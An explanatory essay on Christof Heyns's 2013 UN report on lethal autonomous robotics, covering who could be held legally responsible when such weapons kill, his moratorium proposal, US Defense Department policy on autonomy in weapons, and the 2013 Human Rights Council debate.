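# Christof Heyns's 2013 UN report on lethal autonomous robotics and who answers for their killings

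## What was the 2013 report, and which weapons was it about?

Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) is a United Nations document about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns called them "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs. The report is dated 9 April 2013 and has the UN symbol A/HRC/23/47. Heyns presented it in Geneva on 30 May to the Human Rights Council, the body of member states that handles human rights at the UN. Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*, called it the first in-depth review of the subject under UN auspices. Mary Wareham coordinated a campaign to ban the weapons and had some reason to overstate the report's importance, but the one earlier UN treatment she cites, from 2010, was part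 of a report that also covered other matters.

Heyns (1959–2021) was a human rights lawyer, not a weapons specialist. He was a professor of law at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, where he directed the human rights centre from 1999 to 2006 and then served as dean of law until 2010, according to the memorial volume *Christof Heyns*, from the Centre for Human Rights. He held the UN mandate on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016. Thomas Probert's obituary for the University of Pretoria mentions a doctorate on civil disobedience and much UN work on how police use force against protesters.

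A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on one subject. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that these experts are not UN staff, receive no pay from the UN and serve for six years at most. In Resolution 17/5, from June 2011, the Council told whoever held Heyns's post to examine unlawful killings "in all circumstances and for whatever reason", and to report conclusions and recommendations every year.

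A rapporteur can gather facts, interpret the law and urge governments to act, but such a report is not binding and governments can ignore it. Philip Alston, who held the post before Heyns, complained in an August 2010 report to the United Nations General Assembly that the United States had in effect refused to deal directly with the Council or its rapporteur over targeted killings. A report can still bring a subject to states' attention and give them terms for discussing it.

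### Why an expert on unlawful killing took up the subject

Legally, a weapon that might kill arbitrarily falls within the mandate whether it is used in peacetime or in armed conflict, because international law forbids arbitrary killing in both. Heyns gave a further reason in 2016: other UN bodies deal with weapons in war, but they do not play the same role for domestic policing. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a compilation of the mandate's work, reprints the passage.

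The experience with drones explains why Heyns wrote about a weapon that, on his own account, no state had yet deployed. On 3 November 2002 a missile, allegedly from a US-controlled Predator drone, killed six men in a car in Yemen. Asma Jahangir, then Special Rapporteur, asked the US government to explain how the strike was lawful, and Alston later took over the correspondence. In October 2009, according to UN News' *UN rights expert voices concern over use of unmanned drones* (2009), Alston told a General Assembly committee that concern about drones had "grown dramatically". By then the use of armed drones was established, and the argument was about how to restrain it after the fact.

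Heyns did not want autonomous weapons to follow the path of aeroplanes and drones. Both entered war as surveillance tools, and states at first ruled out using them offensively. In 2013, governments able to build autonomous weapons were likewise saying that they did not envisage using them, but he gave those assurances little weight. He also relied on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to regulate it well, but once it exists, its availability and the interests behind it may block regulation.

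Alston's 2010 report had already raised the subject and explained why human rights groups had left robotics alone. Alston wrote that military research establishments held the information, few human rights experts could follow it, the benefits were easier to see than the drawbacks, and poorer countries stood to suffer most of the harm. Alston added that anything that "smacks of science fiction" seemed out of place in a human rights report. The report asked the Secretary-General to convene soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to consider, among other things, whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. Heyns repeated that proposal in a stronger form.

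The more immediate prompt came on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) called for governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. Its supporting study, the 50-page *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concluded that such weapons could not comply with the law of war and that their use would leave it unclear whom to hold responsible for unlawful attacks.

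Heyns was consulting experts at about the same time. In the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014), he recalled holding the first consultation at Pretoria in 2012, with roboticists, soldiers, philosophers and lawyers. New York University's law school hosted a second that October, and the European University Institute in Florence a third in February 2013. Members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Wareham coordinated, also gave him input several times. Heyns said afterwards that he had learned most from the military people.

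### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Heyns used a definition of lethal autonomous robotics that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch accepted, although they disagreed about what to do with these weapons. It covers robotic systems that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by a human operator. A system must be able to both choose a target and use force against it, so an aircraft that only flies and lands by itself does not qualify.

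Heyns described a robot as a machine with sensors that register its surroundings, processors that determine a response, and effectors that carry it out. He said that calling a robot "autonomous" does not imply that it has free will or moral agency.

Heyns classified weapons by how much they leave for people to do. With a human *in the loop*, a person chooses the target and fires, as the operators of Predator and Reaper drones do. With a human *on the loop*, the machine selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can override it. With humans *out of the loop*, the machine selects and attacks targets without that supervision. Even then, people stay in what Heyns called the "wider loop" because they program the system's goals, decide to activate it and, if necessary, switch it off. The difficulty is how far removed these people are from a particular killing.

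The middle position on the scale, where a person supervises the weapon and can override it, may give that person little real control. Heyns observed that robots often reach decisions in nanoseconds, and that the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. A supervisor who can neither keep up nor see why the machine is about to fire cannot meaningfully override it, and Heyns counted weapons under such supervision as LARs. Human Rights Watch drew the line in the same place. Alston had cited research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once. This supports the point only indirectly, because those operators were not vetoing a machine's choice of target. Heyns did not specify how much time or information a supervisor needs for supervision to be real.

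Heyns also distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting. An autonomous system can work in an open setting, where circumstances change without a fixed pattern. Its behaviour may therefore be unpredictable, especially when it encounters other autonomous systems. This unpredictability causes most of the difficulty over responsibility, because people are generally held responsible for what they could foresee.

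Heyns wrote that, as of April 2013, no state had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, though much of the development was secret. He listed several systems that came close. The Phalanx gun on US warships automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming threats such as anti-ship missiles. Israel's Harpy is a "fire-and-forget" weapon that detects and destroys radar emitters. Samsung Techwin sentry robots in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas used infrared sensors to detect people. Humans operated the robots, though these also had an "automatic mode".

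The Harpy is hard to reconcile with the statement that full autonomy had not arrived. Heyns described it as finding and attacking a radar after launch, which seems to meet his definition, and he called it an "autonomous weapon system". Three years earlier, Alston had listed the same weapon among those with a human in the loop. Heyns may have been reserving "full lethal autonomy" for machines that pick out people in disorderly surroundings, but his definition contains no such limit. Taken literally, it means that some autonomous weapons were already in service.

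### The case for caution

Much of the report is about matters other than responsibility, and it presents the case for the weapons fairly. Machines react far faster than people, and an autonomous weapon can keep operating when an enemy cuts its communications. It also spares the soldiers of the side that uses it. Heyns accepted that the other side could benefit too. Robots would not typically act from revenge, panic or prejudice, and, he wrote, "Robots also do not rape." They could keep a digital record of what they did, which soldiers seldom do. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to stay alive, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if fired upon. Heyns noted that there might even be a duty to use a machine if it could be shown to comply with the law better than soldiers do.

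Whether a machine could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, depends largely on two rules. The rule of *distinction* forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that do not discriminate between civilians and lawful targets. To apply it, a machine would have to tell civilians from fighters and recognise fighters whom the law protects because they are wounded or trying to surrender. Heyns doubted that the sensors of the time were good enough, or that programmers could turn the legal categories into code. The hardest cases arise in insurgencies, where fighters wear no uniform and can be identified only by their conduct. A civilian may lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, and judging that often requires some understanding of what the person intends.

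*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. An attacker must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and a target's value changes as the fighting develops. A bridge that matters a great deal in the morning may hardly matter by evening. Lawyers rely on standards such as good faith and the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", and Heyns thought it remained to be seen whether anyone could translate those into a program.

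Human Rights Watch held that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to abide by either rule. Heyns's answer was "probably less absolute". A system that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might comply, but one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. He mentioned a proposal to leave proportionality to commanders, at least at first, and give machines the rest of the task. Heyns's view seems sounder, because doubts about sensors and software at one stage of engineering cannot support a permanent conclusion.

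Heyns also worried that the weapons would make it easier to go to war. He counted people's reluctance to die, to lose those they love and to kill among the restraints on the use of force. This restraint is weaker when a state sends machines. Its public may lose interest, and the decision to fight may become a matter of money and diplomacy. Even if each conflict then killed fewer people, more frequent conflicts could raise the total.

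Critics of this reasoning reply that it would condemn any technology that protects soldiers, including smart bombs. Heyns answered that reducing a side's risk differs in kind from removing it, since a conflict in which one party faces no danger looks more like one-sided killing than war. His answer only partly succeeds, because a drone pilot thousands of miles away already runs no physical risk, and Heyns conceded that drones and high-altitude bombing had already raised problems that autonomous weapons take to an extreme. Autonomy also removes the need for a person to pull the trigger. He offered no figures on whether safer means of fighting have led states to fight more often, so his argument remains a plausible prediction.

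Heyns was also concerned about the weapons being used outside war. Human rights law limits lethal force in policing more strictly than international humanitarian law limits it in war. A government could also use the machines against demonstrators without fearing that the machines would refuse an order.

Heyns also raised the objection that even if autonomous weapons obeyed the law and saved lives on average, it might be wrong in itself for a machine to decide who is killed, including enemy soldiers, because a human being ought to make that decision and carry the weight of it. He called this consideration overriding, meaning that if it is correct, no level of technical competence can justify deployment. It is hard to say how firmly he held this view, because he introduced it as a question, then stated outright that machines should not have life and death powers over humans, and in his conclusions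 reported only "widespread concern" on the point.

Heyns took a position between those who wanted a blanket ban and those who regarded the weapons as a legitimate military advance. He described the report as "a call for pause" and asked states to adopt national moratoria while they worked out a common framework. He also placed the burden of proof on those who wish to deploy the weapons, who must offer considerable proof that a specific use should be permitted in particular circumstances. That goes beyond states' existing duty to check whether any rule of law prohibits a new weapon. Heyns did not settle who would judge the proof, or by what test. In 2014 he told the University of Pretoria that the real question about technology in targeting was "how big a role it should be allowed to play".

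Better engineering might resolve the doubts about distinction and proportionality, but it would not by itself settle which people, if any, the law can properly hold responsible when an autonomous weapon selects and kills someone the law protects. Alston had already asked this question in 2010, and Heyns gave it seven paragraphs. Such a killing will happen sooner or later, and the machine cannot be held responsible because it has no moral agency. Heyns named the people who might be: the programmers, those who built or sold the hardware, the commander, the subordinates who deployed the weapon, and the political leaders above them.

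## Whom could the law hold responsible, and why did the report doubt each answer?

Heyns discussed responsibility in general terms, but the example of a civilian carrying a large piece of metal makes the argument easier to follow. Suppose a foreign army is fighting insurgents in a town, and an officer sends an autonomous weapon to patrol it. A man walks home with a steel pipe on his shoulder. The weapon's software classifies him as a fighter with a rocket launcher, and the weapon kills him. Nobody in the army wanted him dead or knew he was there.

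His family might seek legal accountability in three ways. A criminal court can punish a person, a civil court can order a person, a company or a government to pay compensation, and the man's own state can demand reparation under international law from the state whose army killed him. Heyns called both individual and state responsibility fundamental, because violations are harder to deter if nobody expects to answer for them. Yet the report leaves the state off its list of who might be held responsible, and returns to state responsibility only at the end, among the possible remedies. Its argument that there may be a gap in responsibility is therefore mostly about criminal and civil liability.

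A civilian's death does not by itself prove a crime. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, but some civilians die in attacks that comply with it. A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller's example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank". That soldier has made a mistake but committed no war crime. If a frightened private had shot the man with the pipe, quite possibly nobody would have gone to prison for that either.

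### The commander, the subordinate and the minister

Heyns started with the military ranks, where criminal responsibility traditionally falls first. A commander who orders a crime is directly guilty of it. Command responsibility covers a commander who did not order the crime but "knew or should have known" that a subordinate planned it, and neither prevented nor punished it. Because human subordinates are also autonomous, the rule might extend to robots, but Heyns doubted that commanders would understand the complex programming well enough to deserve criminal liability. He left the question open.

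Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), again written with Harvard's clinic, developed this doubt into a full argument. Command responsibility requires that the subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine without intentions cannot commit one. It also requires knowledge, and appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wanted information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". They did not convict commanders merely for failing to look for it. The "should have known" wording in the International Criminal Court's statute is arguably stricter. Suppose a weapon of the same model had killed a man with a shovel a month earlier. Human Rights Watch asked whether that would put the commander on notice about one machine or every machine of its type, and about one kind of error or several. Until a commander is warned, a weapon could repeat its error without any human having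 a duty to stop it. Even a commander who had been warned might be unable to call off a weapon that acts too fast or has lost contact, and punishing the machine afterwards would be pointless.

The international lawyer Michael Schmitt (2013) had already rejected this reasoning in a reply to *Losing Humanity* published two months before Heyns's report. Heyns cited the reply, but not in the passage on responsibility. Schmitt treats the machine as a weapon, and the people who program and operate it as the commander's subordinates. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into a place where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander who ordered the attack, or knew of it and did nothing, is also guilty. On this view the machine's lack of intentions does not matter, because the operator commits the crime. Human Rights Watch answered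 that the operator would still escape responsibility if they did not foresee civilian deaths.

Each side is right about a different version of the case. If test reports showed the software confusing pipes with launchers, and the subordinate had read them before launching the weapon into a crowded town, Schmitt's analysis applies and a court could convict. If the weapon had instead passed demanding tests with pipes, tools and umbrellas, and failed that afternoon because of an odd reflection, nobody had the state of mind that a war crime requires. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) makes the same distinction, calling attacks that a commander ordered or knowingly tolerated "the easy cases" and a serious violation in which no individual acted intentionally or recklessly "the hard case".

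Heyns's worry about programming matters most in cases between these two versions, where a court has to decide what the commander should have known. The worry seems overstated, because a commander needs to know how the weapon behaves in the conditions where it will operate, and can know that without being able to read its code. The US Department of Defense directive of November 2012, which Schmitt quotes, requires training and doctrine that let operators and commanders understand a system's capabilities and limits before it enters service. A commander who skipped that training would be easier to blame, but training doesn't make anyone answerable for an unforeseeable error.

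Heyns also listed political leaders and the subordinates who deploy the weapon, but examined neither. Command responsibility has applied to civilian superiors since the Second World War. A minister could therefore face charges for leaving the weapon in service despite knowing that it was unlawfully killing civilians and having the power to withdraw it, but not for approving its purchase based on good test results.

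### The programmer, the manufacturer and the lawsuit

A programmer who deliberately made the weapon attack civilians would be criminally responsible, as Schmitt says, but the programmers in the pipe case had no such intention. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a broader claim in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, which Heyns cited. According to *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018), Sparrow holds that a learning machine's autonomy breaks the connection between its designers and its results, so blaming them is unfair. Royakkers and Olsthoorn side with Marcus Schulzke's reply that a machine may find new solutions, but only within limits its designers set in its initial programming. That seems correct, but it makes designers answerable for setting the limits too wide, which is usually a charge of carelessness and falls well short of a war crime.

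Heyns considered programmers and manufacturers mainly as people whom victims might sue. Some writers had proposed a scheme like strict product liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product without proof of fault. Heyns objected that national product liability law was largely untested on robots. He also noted that a vast number of people contribute to such a weapon, and probably none of them understands how all its parts interact. Victims would also have to sue from abroad, often without the money to do so.

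The number of people who contribute to a machine is a good reason not to put one engineer on trial, but a weaker objection to holding the company liable. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show that anyone at the company understood the whole machine. The objection that victims would struggle to sue is much stronger. The family of the man with the pipe would need foreign lawyers and software experts, and the government concerned could call the evidence a state secret.

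Human Rights Watch examined how such a suit might fare in the United States, whose courts it considered unusually friendly to claimants. The family could allege a manufacturing defect, meaning that the weapon did not work as designed. Courts often infer such a defect from the failure itself, as when a car's brakes give out. But a civilian's death does not prove that a weapon malfunctioned, since a working weapon may also kill civilians, sometimes lawfully. The family could instead allege a defective design. Some courts ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect, but they have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Others weigh a product's risks against its benefits and compare it with safer alternatives, but a new kind of weapon may have few alternatives.

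US law would probably block a lawsuit by the family. It shields the government from claims over combat, over policy choices such as which weapons to buy, and over events in foreign countries. It also shields contractors who build to government-approved specifications, provided they do not hide known dangers. After the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the passengers' heirs could not sue either the United States or the manufacturer of the air-defence system. Human Rights Watch rightly presents this immunity as an obstacle to accountability for autonomous weapons, but autonomy did not create it. A human crew decided to fire on Flight 655, and the family of a man killed by an ordinary missile would face the same immunity.

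### The state

State responsibility is the easiest of the three to establish. The man's state would have to show that the killing was attributable to the other state and breached an obligation that state owed. An army's use of its weapons counts as its state's conduct, even if no soldier is guilty. Human Rights Watch, which finds gaps in the other kinds of responsibility, concedes that this one could be assigned "relatively easily". Magdalena Pacholska likewise argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility, though it may complicate individual responsibility.

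Enforcement is harder because governments bring these claims, and the man's government may not want to if it invited the foreign army in. The family cannot simply sue the foreign state at home, because the International Court of Justice held in 2012, in a case between Germany and Italy, that states keep their immunity from such suits even for serious violations. Reparation also does not punish any individual, and Human Rights Watch quotes the Nuremberg judges, who said that international crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that states must answer as well as individuals. He accepts that a guilty mind may be impossible to prove once machines act too fast for people to supervise, and he does not want courts to stretch criminal law to the point of unfairness.

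### Does it add up to impunity?

Heyns concluded that if none of the candidates is a fair and workable choice, nobody will be responsible, and the result will be "impunity for all LAR use". He did not show that the condition holds, because he passed over two of the candidates and left open whether the commander could be held responsible.

A further weakness in the reasoning is that each candidate may escape responsibility in some cases without all of them escaping in the same case. Sparrow accepts that designers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility to whoever deploys it anyway. So if the programmers had warned the army about pipes, the officer who ignored the warning would be at fault. If they had concealed the problem, they would be at fault and the officer might be innocent. Everyone escapes only if nobody knew about the flaw or had reason to look for it.

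In that situation the inference does have some force for criminal law. If a programmer, a tester and a commander each made a small, excusable error, a court cannot add these errors together to convict any of them. But a civil court can divide damages among several defendants, and a state is responsible for the combined result of what its officials did.

The phrase "all LAR use" is too broad. A commander who sent the weapon into the town to kill civilians would be guilty of a war crime, and the weapon's autonomy would be no defence. Human Rights Watch accepts this, but adds that the operator and the programmers might blame one another, making the intention hard to prove.

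Heyns then argued that if a weapon's nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for what it does, the weapon should be considered "abhorrent" and its use unethical and unlawful. No treaty contains that rule. The footnote cites Sparrow's article and a chapter on robot ethics by Gianmarco Veruggio and Keith Abney. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that using an autonomous weapon is wrong because none of the designers, the commander or the machine can fairly be held responsible for its choices. This is a serious moral argument, but the established grounds for prohibiting weapons, which Heyns himself set out later in the report, are different and include indiscriminate effects and unnecessary suffering. Heyns might have relied on the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that appeals to humanity and the public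 conscience, but Schmitt reads it as a failsafe for matters that no treaty covers. The sentence about abhorrent weapons is best read as a proposal for what the law should be.

### How much of a gap is tolerable?

Sparrow's premise that a just war allows no gaps in responsibility is also open to challenge. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, gives the example of a bridge over a river that is usually two metres deep and has not risen above five metres in 200 years. An eight-metre flood brings the bridge down and kills people. If the engineers took due care, nobody is responsible for the deaths, and nobody concludes that building bridges is wrong. Müller would set technical standards for autonomous weapons, hold manufacturers to them, and blame soldiers who use a weapon in conditions for which it was not licensed. He would treat any remaining deaths as accidents.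 He agrees that a weapon which often produced killings without a responsible person would be unacceptable.

Müller is right that a rule against every possible gap would condemn much ordinary engineering. The comparison is less convincing about who bears the risk. People who live near a bridge also use it, whereas the man with the pipe got nothing from the foreign army's weapon unless it killed fewer civilians than soldiers would have. Müller only predicts that it would.

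Heller makes the related point that a gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. Bo agrees that a gap already exists, noting how rarely anyone is prosecuted for unlawful attacks in battle, but she does not accept that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors, because most military AI works in combination with people. She cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. A source in that reporting said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Although a person formally approved each of those strikes, this does not guarantee that anyone exercised judgement for which a court could hold them to account. When Bo wrote, in May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed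 with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system, so courts had not tested either side's predictions.

Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, observes that the debate over autonomous weapons was long about whether individuals can be criminally liable at all, but is increasingly about which mode of responsibility would fit. Thompson Chengeta, who assisted Heyns with the report, had already written about these weapons and the modes of responsibility in international law in *Accountability Gap* (2016).

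### What Heyns thought might close the gap

The summary of the 2013 report is more pessimistic than the body. It warns that deployment may be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised", but in the body Heyns wrote only of a "potential" gap in accountability and suggested several ways to close it.

One proposal was to assign responsibility before anyone uses the weapon. In the pipe case, a named officer would have agreed in advance to answer for whatever the weapon did. Royakkers and Olsthoorn favour a version proposed by the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in which a sufficiently senior officer signs a "blank check" and the army does not deploy the weapon if nobody will sign. This would work well for discipline, dismissal or compensation, but it is a doubtful basis for imprisonment, because volunteering to take the blame does not give the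 officer a guilty mind.

Heyns also suggested that weapons carry recording devices, and that someone review the footage after every lethal use, whatever the status of the person killed. Müller thinks such records would narrow today's gaps in responsibility, since war crimes cases often fail for lack of reliable information. For the man's family, this may be the most useful of the proposals. A recording could show what the sensors picked up and whether the same error had happened before, and after one review the commander could no longer claim not to know about it. But the army would still control the footage, and Heyns did not say who should review it.

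The remaining suggestions were to split responsibility among the candidates, to amend the rules on command responsibility, and to rely more on the state, except where armed groups use the weapons. An amendment could answer the objection that a machine cannot commit a crime, for example by making it an offence for a commander to fail to prevent foreseeable unlawful killings by a weapon. Heyns did not develop these ideas in detail. Even so, they make it hard to argue that no adequate system "can be devised". The body of the report supports only the weaker claim that none yet existed.

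### The moral vacuum

If the man were instead a fighter who really was carrying a rocket launcher, killing him would be lawful, so there would be no wrong for anyone to answer for legally. But Heyns thought there could be a vacuum of moral responsibility as well as a legal one, and the moral one might remain here because no human being had considered this death and accepted the moral burden of it.

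Heyns looked for support in existing law. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants to be commanded by a person, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human decision to kill, so that any death without one is arbitrary. The Hague rule proves little, since a person can command a force without choosing each target. Heyns also appealed to history. After two world wars, the people who had made the central military decisions founded the United Nations, and nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. He saw this as a long-term effect of insisting on human responsibility for killing, but many other things, including nuclear weapons, could explain the absence of a global war. A better argument is that a machine built to meet the legal minimum will never show more mercy than the law demands, as soldiers sometimes do.

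Heyns later relied more heavily on the objection from dignity, which better liability rules would not answer. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) discusses accountability briefly and dignity at length. Heyns still held that a lack of accountability can itself violate the right to life, but he now tied accountability to control. He argued that blame can be apportioned when humans have meaningful control over the use of force, even at the outer edge of the decision, but that without such control it is hard to see how anyone can be responsible. He called worries about accuracy and accountability "pragmatic" objections, which better technology or reformed law might overcome. The objection from dignity was one of principle: a person whom an algorithm selects for death becomes an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to anyone's humanity. In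 2013 he had asked for a pause, but he now concluded that states should not allow fully autonomous weapons to be used against people at all, even if the weapons could save many lives.

Heyns admitted that people under attack in modern wars seldom have a real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but insisted that the possibility had never quite disappeared. He gave the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who could lawfully have shot down a crippled American bomber in December 1943 but instead escorted it to safety.

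## What did the report ask states to do, and what did they do?

In 2013 Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to call on every state to declare its own moratorium on lethal autonomous robotics. States would stop "at least" testing, making, assembling, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using them. Each moratorium would last until there was an internationally agreed framework for the weapons. He also made the request to states directly, so that no government had to wait for the Council. By 2017 he had gone further and wanted states to rule out using fully autonomous weapons against people.

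Heyns appears to have left research and development off that list deliberately, since elsewhere in the report he included them among the activities that arms control agreements typically restrict. He wrote that respect for free scientific study discourages governments from regulating research, and that the same robot can defuse a bomb or carry a gun. But he also warned of "technology creep", in which small advances add up almost unnoticed to a grave danger. By asking for a moratorium on "at least" the listed activities, he left states free to go further. Under this moratorium, a company could keep writing software to recognise targets but could not test a weapon that used it. Few armies would buy an untested weapon, so the moratorium would still have held back the last stage of development.

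The UN's press release of 30 May 2013 misstated Heyns's recommendation. Wittes (2013), in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, reproduces the text, which announces a call for a global pause in "development and deployment", a broader request than the report makes. When the release restates the recommendation, it leaves out "at least" and testing, which makes the request narrower than the report's.

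### Why a pause, and what was to happen during it

Heyns wanted moratoria to give states time to decide on an approach before anyone took steps that would be hard to reverse. He also thought that forecasts about the weapons would influence investment and so become more likely to come true. He could argue for a pause without showing that the weapons could never comply with the law, a claim he did not believe.

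The moratorium's weak point is that it would last until states agreed on a framework, so a government that was happy with it could prolong it by refusing to agree to one. To a state that wanted the weapons, that would look much like a ban.

The report's definition of lethal autonomous robotics also caused trouble. In the Council's debate, the US delegate pointed out that America's Aegis and Patriot air defences already met the basic definition, because for decades they had been able to engage incoming missiles autonomously under human supervision. Read literally, a moratorium on use would have required the United States to switch that mode off. Heyns can hardly have intended this, but he wrote no exception for it. International forums still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

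As a way to end the pause, Heyns invited the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's chief human rights official, to convene a High Level Panel of experts in fields from robotics and military operations to philosophy. Within a year, the panel would report on the technology, assess whether existing law was adequate and propose a framework.

Heyns also asked states to disclose at least the procedure they follow when they check whether new weapons are lawful, and to be as open as possible about the measures they use to test robotic systems. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state does this itself, in good faith, and need not publish the result.

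Heyns did not connect this request with responsibility, but the two are closely related. In the case of the man with the steel pipe, a court deciding what the commander should have known would want to know whether anyone had tested the software on people carrying tools. An Article 36 review would not itself determine who must answer for a mistake, since it covers only whether the weapon can be used lawfully.

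The report's request to developers was the vaguest. It asked them to draw up codes of conduct, or strengthen existing ones, in line with humanitarian and human rights law, but did not say who would enforce the codes.

### The American directive

Heyns believed the United States had already taken a first step. On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. Heyns read it as a ban on developing and fielding autonomous weapons unless officials followed certain procedures. He commended it as "a form of moratorium" and hoped it would help win support for moratoria elsewhere.

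The department replaced the text in January 2023 but kept its central formula. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area that its commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Heyns's moratorium made no such exception for air defences.

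None of this requires a person to approve each target. War on the Rocks fairly describes the senior approvals as two rounds of review on top of the usual checks. This is far weaker than a moratorium, which would stop everyone until states agreed on rules, because a weapon can go ahead once senior officials approve it. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). If the first version slowed anything down, confusion may have been part of the reason. An expert told Breaking Defense (2023) the following month that it had not been clear whom to approach to start a review.

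The directive assigns responsibility only in general terms. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, and personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. Heyns had suggested naming an officer who would answer for a particular weapon, but the directive does not do this. The approvals do identify the officials who judged the weapon fit for service, which could help an inquiry even where no one is guilty of a crime.

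On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before then, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Its passage on accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and the privacy of American citizens, and does not mention unlawful killing.

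Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a hasty revision that weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked what would prevent them. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

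Congress may write part of the Pentagon's policy into law, which would stop the Pentagon from changing that part on its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The second phrase is closer to Heyns's concern than anything in the directive, though it does not specify what happens when someone fails in that responsibility.

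Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising to field unmanned weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command to begin work by October 2027. The command would cover drones and unmanned systems generally, many of which a person still controls, but it is hard to see any sign of a pause in these plans.

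### The debate of 30 May 2013

States first discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum when Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council. The fullest record is the transcripts Wareham made from the UN's video and published for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban and had lobbied delegates for weeks. The transcripts contain the UN interpreters' words for states that did not speak in English.

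The transcripts are a better guide than campaigners' summaries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) counts Britain as the only state to oppose a moratorium or a ban. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by Article 36, a British group in the campaign, also says Britain rejected the moratorium. In the transcript, the British delegate called existing international law sufficient and refused to support a ban, but did not mention the moratorium. Article 36's paper also says the European Union called existing law sufficient, but its delegate had said only that the law of war governs the weapons.

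Pakistan's delegate went further than Heyns, arguing that states should "move beyond national moratoria" and consider a ban, as they had done with blinding laser weapons. Sierra Leone endorsed the moratorium in Heyns's own words, and Cuba supported it too. None of the states that Heyns had named as building weapons with some autonomy supported the moratorium. China thought the subject needed more study, and Russia stressed openness about development.

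The campaign welcomed the report and urged states to adopt the moratorium at once, as "a first step" towards a treaty banning the weapons. Heyns had left open what the eventual framework would permit. Governments that might have accepted a moratorium had some reason to be wary if its keenest supporters had already decided that it should lead to a ban.

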